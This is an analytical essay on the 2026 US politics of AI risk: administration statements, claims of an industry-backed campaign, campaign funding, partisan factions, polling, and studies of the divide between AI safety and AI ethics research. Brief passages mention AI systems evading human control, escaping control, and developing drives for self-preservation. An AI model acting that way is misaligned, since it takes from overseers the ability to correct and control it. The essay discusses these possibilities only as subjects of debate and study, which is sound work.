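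The administration's tone then softened. On 29 September the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, and Vance praised working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which used its first meeting to commission a report on risks that included the control of models. According to Reuters, he said in early November that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Trump opposed strict regulation throughout, but in two months he had gone from calling the danger a hoax to saying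 it had to be managed.

#### Who was behind it?

Johnston collected hostile tweets and alleges, based on them, that the industry was supporting the campaign. He traces much of the posting to an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups that oppose AI regulation, including Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. He also lists the All-In podcast, whose hosts include Trump's adviser David Sacks.

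Johnston is a party to the fight as the founder of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter scrutiny of AI companies. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) notes that the nonprofit also runs Model Republic, which published his article. The Midas Project refuses money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders, but its policy doesn't rule out money from foundations that fund AI safety. OpenAI has subpoenaed Johnston for documents. In an interview quoted by Landymore, he said the request covered what his group had discussed with former employees.

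Johnston's evidence shows that people with a financial or political interest in preventing regulation were vocal, but it is weaker evidence that they coordinated. When 173 million people see a resignation, accounts that share an enemy will tend to post about it at the same time, whether or not they planned to. Johnston acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, that a few were on the left, and that well-funded groups are working hard to publicise AI risk.

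The people he accuses make the same charge against the other side. Sacks has blamed AI alarm on a rich "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Two weeks before Johnston's article, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the wave of warnings was a "psyop", a covert influence campaign, tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI, Basu reported. Their argument has the same weakness as Johnston's, since funding can explain why a message spreads but not whether it is true. They would also have to explain why more than 1,000 employees of AI labs had endorsed slowing down in July, before the resignation.

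#### Campaign money

Both sides spent money on the November midterm elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

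Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October the committees favouring safety had become a major source of money, while Leading the Future reported no new donations for the latest quarter. Building the Future, its new sister committee for data centres, also reported none, but had just spent $400,000 in South Carolina. A quarter without donations does not mean an empty account, and the newsletter that published the report belongs to the Tarbell Center, a journalism organisation which receives funding from Coefficient Giving. Still, the figures come from official filings, and they make it hard to describe either side as a small group of amateurs facing a rich opponent.

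### Does the conflict follow party lines?

Republican politicians disagree about AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes three camps. Sceptics, many of them religious or populist, worry about jobs, children and the power of large technology companies. They include Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis. Their word for the future they fear, "technofeudalism", comes from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Techno-optimists such as Sacks and Andreessen want rapid development and a federal law to stop states from writing their own rules. They are the smallest camp but have the most money and influence in the administration. The third camp, which includes most elected Republicans, falls between the other two but usually sides with the optimists. The magazine's example is Senator Ted Cruz.

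The magazine's account does not mention "woke AI". Opposition to it is one of the few positions that populists and venture capitalists can share, which may be why it led so easily to an executive order. Bannon's side is closer to many Democrats than to Andreessen on whether to restrain AI companies. Other hawkish conservatives don't always agree with the optimists either. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank that is otherwise friendly to AI, opposes the chip sales to China that Sacks supports.

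The left is split over whether to believe the warnings. The left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo ran a piece headlined *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, which expresses much the same suspicion as Sacks's talk of a psyop, though the site suspects the AI industry. People who think the industry exaggerates its products' power have little reason to demand a halt on grounds of extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders takes the technology's power seriously and in December 2025 called for a national moratorium on new data centres. *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, combines the two attitudes. The group's director, Evan Greer, distrusts "self-interested billionaires" but believes them when they say the technology is dangerous, and wants strict regulation to address both existing and future harm.

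Voters were less divided over AI in 2025 than the president's posts suggest. That June, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, counting independents who lean towards each party, were more concerned. In April and May, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Among Democrats, 88% chose to keep the rules, as did 79% of Republicans. The parties differed most clearly on trust. In another Pew survey that spring, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, though this gap may have had more to do with who was president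 than with AI.

All three surveys are more than a year old and predate Trump's "hoax" posts. Polling by Blue Rose Research, which Johnston cites, suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September 2026 than in the preceding year. Voters who had not thought much about AI in 2025 may have since taken their party's side.

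## Do the camps match how people disagree?

Most faction maps either set doomers against ethicists or leave the ethicists out. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) try to reconcile the two groups and argue that the split between them is largely a stereotype. They rely heavily on examples from press articles, blogs and social media posts, and did not measure what researchers believe. They also withheld some references and thanked nobody by name because of "the sensitivity of the topic", apparently thinking that people could get into trouble for helping with the paper.

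According to the stereotype, ethicists think AI's problems are fundamentally social, dismiss the excitement about AI as hype, and hold developers responsible for what they build. Safety researchers supposedly think the problems are technical, believe the hype, and think developers are only partly in control because companies and countries are competing.

Ethicists say that safety researchers put probabilities on catastrophes without evidence, come from a narrow and privileged group, and attract money and political access that are needed more for work on present harms. Bristow and colleagues cite Emily Bender's remark that AI will probably hurt elites only after it has hurt everybody else. Safety researchers answer that ethicists use insults in place of arguments and dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering what developers might build from them. They also say that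 if AI does escape control, fixing only today's harms will have been futile.

### The "TESCREAL" charge

Some ethicists also think that the AI safety field has a corrupt ideology. Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope to remake humanity through technology, and some ethicists trace them back to eugenics. According to Häggström, a mathematician who sides with AI safety, Torres argues that safety researchers and accelerationists have the same roots, and predicts that the researchers who now want a slowdown will therefore join the race to superintelligence once they believe they can control it.

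Häggström concedes that some of the evidence fits. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept racing to develop AI. But he accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology" and of misleadingly cutting a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton. They quoted Hinton calling superintelligence a more serious threat than bias, but left out the end of the sentence, where he said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

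Defenders of AI safety reply that the charge lumps together separate ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people working on it believe. That seems right, since someone's intellectual background may help predict what they will do if they come to think AI is controllable, but it can't show whether it is. The Foundation for Freedom Online's attack on AI safety, which comes from the right, doesn't settle that question either. Bristow and colleagues add that even the critics are unsure how many AI developers hold TESCREAL views.

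### What the two fields disagree about

According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers and ethicists disagree most deeply about how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect that somebody will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethicists think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Disputes about urgency, money and good faith largely follow from this. The two fields also differ in their moral priorities, with safety research leaning towards protecting as many people as possible, including future generations, and AI ethics towards helping the people who already bear most of the burdens.

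They also agree that somebody should restrain the technology companies, and they support many of the same policies. An essay in TIME gives the example of independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch a system evading human control. On many other questions, someone's camp doesn't reliably predict their opinion. These include whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download, whether the power of AI companies threatens democracy, and whether anyone can measure intelligence as a single quantity.

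### Two questions that sort the camps

Many of the alliances make more sense when one separates two questions: whether AI will soon transform the world, and whether governments should restrain it.

| | Governments should restrain AI | Governments should mostly leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon transform the world | Safety advocates | Accelerationists |
| It won't | Many ethicists | Some sceptics of existential risk |

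Safety advocates share a forecast with accelerationists and a policy with ethicists. Torres emphasises the forecast and sees a family dispute between safety advocates and accelerationists, while Häggström emphasises the policy and wants safety researchers and ethicists to unite. Häggström notes that people have proposed all three alliances of two camps against one, including ethicists with accelerationists. In a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential risk, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Häggström counts LeCun as an accelerationist and Mitchell as an ethicist. They could argue the same side because both reject the claim that AI poses an existential risk, whatever they think about regulation.

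The "woke AI" dispute adds a third question, which is whose values a chatbot should express. A person's answers to the first two don't determine their answer to this one. Someone who thinks chatbots are ordinary products can object to their politics, and so can Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter.

Many people don't fit this scheme. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that he had concerns about the future even as "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist". He opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, in 2024 and supported its milder successor, SB 53, in 2025. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future shares the ethicists' distrust of AI companies but believes the companies' warnings. "Restrain" can also mean anything from a duty to publish safety plans to a worldwide ban.

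Two attempts to measure beliefs support parts of the scheme. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Respondents who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always turn it off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Respondents in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. That looks much like a split between sceptics and doomers, but many respondents were in between. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Only 10% of the people Field invited took part. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme Field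 belonged to.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to extract optimists' and pessimists' arguments about extinction, jobs and human relationships from the Lex Fridman podcast. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their moral views. This counts against the phrase "culture war", which implies a fight over values. But a podcast that interviews leading advocates and critics of AI is a narrow sample, and comparing optimists with pessimists can't show how far ethicists and safety researchers differ in their values. Disagreements about forecasts aren't necessarily easier to resolve, either. The paper cites an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months, after which their views had converged only a little.

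### Do the two fields work apart?

The best evidence for a real divide comes from who writes papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "algorithmic bias" for ethics, and had a language model discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They labeled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from that field's list, and mixed otherwise. They classified each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

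Roytburg and Miller then calculated homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people of the same type. It was 83.1%, significantly higher than in the same network with randomly shuffled labels. When they traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, 58% of the chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from a few prolific people connecting the whole network.

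Other results suggest a smaller gap than the "schism" Roytburg and Miller describe. The network includes only authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them were mixed. That is hard to reconcile with 83.1% homophily, unless the calculation excluded mixed authors or counted links between two of them as links within a group. Chains of up to five co-author links connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But such chains connected only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were no closer to one another than to safety researchers.

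The keywords don't closely match the journalists' camps either. The safety list includes "jailbreaking", "guardrails" and "explainability", and many people who write about those subjects may have no opinion on human extinction.

Co-authorship is also weak evidence about beliefs. People write papers with their supervisors, their students and colleagues who know the same methods, and two people who write a paper together on testing chatbots can disagree completely about whether AI will kill everyone. Groups can also rarely write together without being in conflict, as is presumably true of heart specialists and cancer specialists. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, which doesn't rule out an exchange of ideas.

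*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the content of 3,555 papers. Half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the rest came from an earlier collection of safety papers and from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. One of the two authors sorted them by the risks and remedies in their titles and abstracts. Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one field, such as people's lack of recourse against automated decisions (AI ethics) and AI systems that improve themselves (AI safety). But both fields worked on explaining how models reach their answers, on unreliable benchmarks, on weak governance and on malicious use.

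The two authors also had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement", which they define as a deliberate refusal to engage. The scores can't show that a refusal was deliberate, since a paper on a technical method may ignore AI ethics simply because the subject doesn't come up. Only 32 papers, fewer than 1%, confronted the other field directly, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely to do so as safety papers. The scores are also rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of them, they agreed with the model only moderately at first. Agreement improved after they had read the model's reasons, so the final agreement figure isn't an independent check.

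Most researchers in these fields therefore seem to ignore each other in print rather than argue. The loud arguments took place in open letters, in interviews and on social media, which neither study covers. When papers did engage with the other field, they often dealt with the values that AI systems should follow. About a third of the papers that confronted the other field or tried to bridge the gap discussed moral reasoning, and a similar share discussed how to teach models human preferences. Each topic appeared in about 10% of the disengaged papers. Conservatives who complain about "woke AI" are also arguing about which values AI systems should follow.

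### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Ethicists' most practical complaint is that the doomers take up attention that other problems need. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that this happens because people and institutions have finite attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Häggström points out that the effect could go either way. If the total attention to AI's dangers is fixed, more for one field means less for the other, but warnings about extinction might also make people take all of AI's dangers more seriously.

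Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments run in 2024. There were 10,800 participants, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. They read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

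The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller rise was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That points towards distraction, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

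This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias. But people can rate every problem as worrying, while a budget forces them to choose between problems. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank items in the first two experiments, which forces a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. A student survey by Friedrich, which BlueDot Impact summarises, is consistent with their main result. Making AI safety more prominent in students' minds increased their support for solving the problems that ethicists study.

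Neither experiment tests ethicists' claims about funders and regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same reservation, and cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. The agenda of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 gives this view some support. Three of the four discussions of risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness.

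The evidence on money suggests the opposite. In August 2023, at the height of the complaints, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million to Gebru's research institute. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Häggström concludes that AI ethics probably gained attention and resources that year, but he doesn't treat the matter as settled, since ethicists might have received even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

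Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the complaint into steps. Critics often say, for example, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. To support this complaint, they would have to show that both increased, that talk of extinction was the cause, and that the increase drew effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and for much of the talk of extinction.

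### Does the framing make the conflict worse?

Several writers think that describing the debate as a fight between camps does harm. Bristow and colleagues draw on research into political conflict to argue that when opinions come in two fixed bundles, people stereotype their opponents more easily and there are fewer "surprising validators", people who agree with the other side on some point and can explain it to their own. They fear this will lead to deadlock over regulation, and in a published abstract they extend the warning to the dispute between accelerationists and people who want caution. In September 2024 they thought the divide was not yet entirely partisan. Two years later Trump was blaming Democrats for the fear of AI. That fits their warning, but campaign money and the older fight over content moderation could have produced the same result on their own.

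*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares manifesto-style texts by existential risk proponents, accelerationists and critical scholars, and argues that such stories could narrow the range of policies governments consider. But manifestos are a poor guide to how much people disagree, because people write them to set their position apart from others. Neither group of authors measured the effect of the framing. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could measure it by giving some readers a report about warring camps and others the same news without the camps, then asking both groups which compromises they would accept.

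The most specific complaint is in *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball works. It argues that hostility between "accelerationists" and "safetyists" makes productive compromise impossible and distorts what both sides notice. In its account, safetyists obsess about the other side's super PACs and accelerationists fret about SB 53, while defenders of the status quo, who usually have more influence, get little scrutiny. The point about attention is plausible, though the commentary offers no data. "Impossible" is too strong, because SB 53 was itself a compromise. It requires developers of the most advanced models to be open about safety, and California's governor signed it a few weeks before the commentary appeared.
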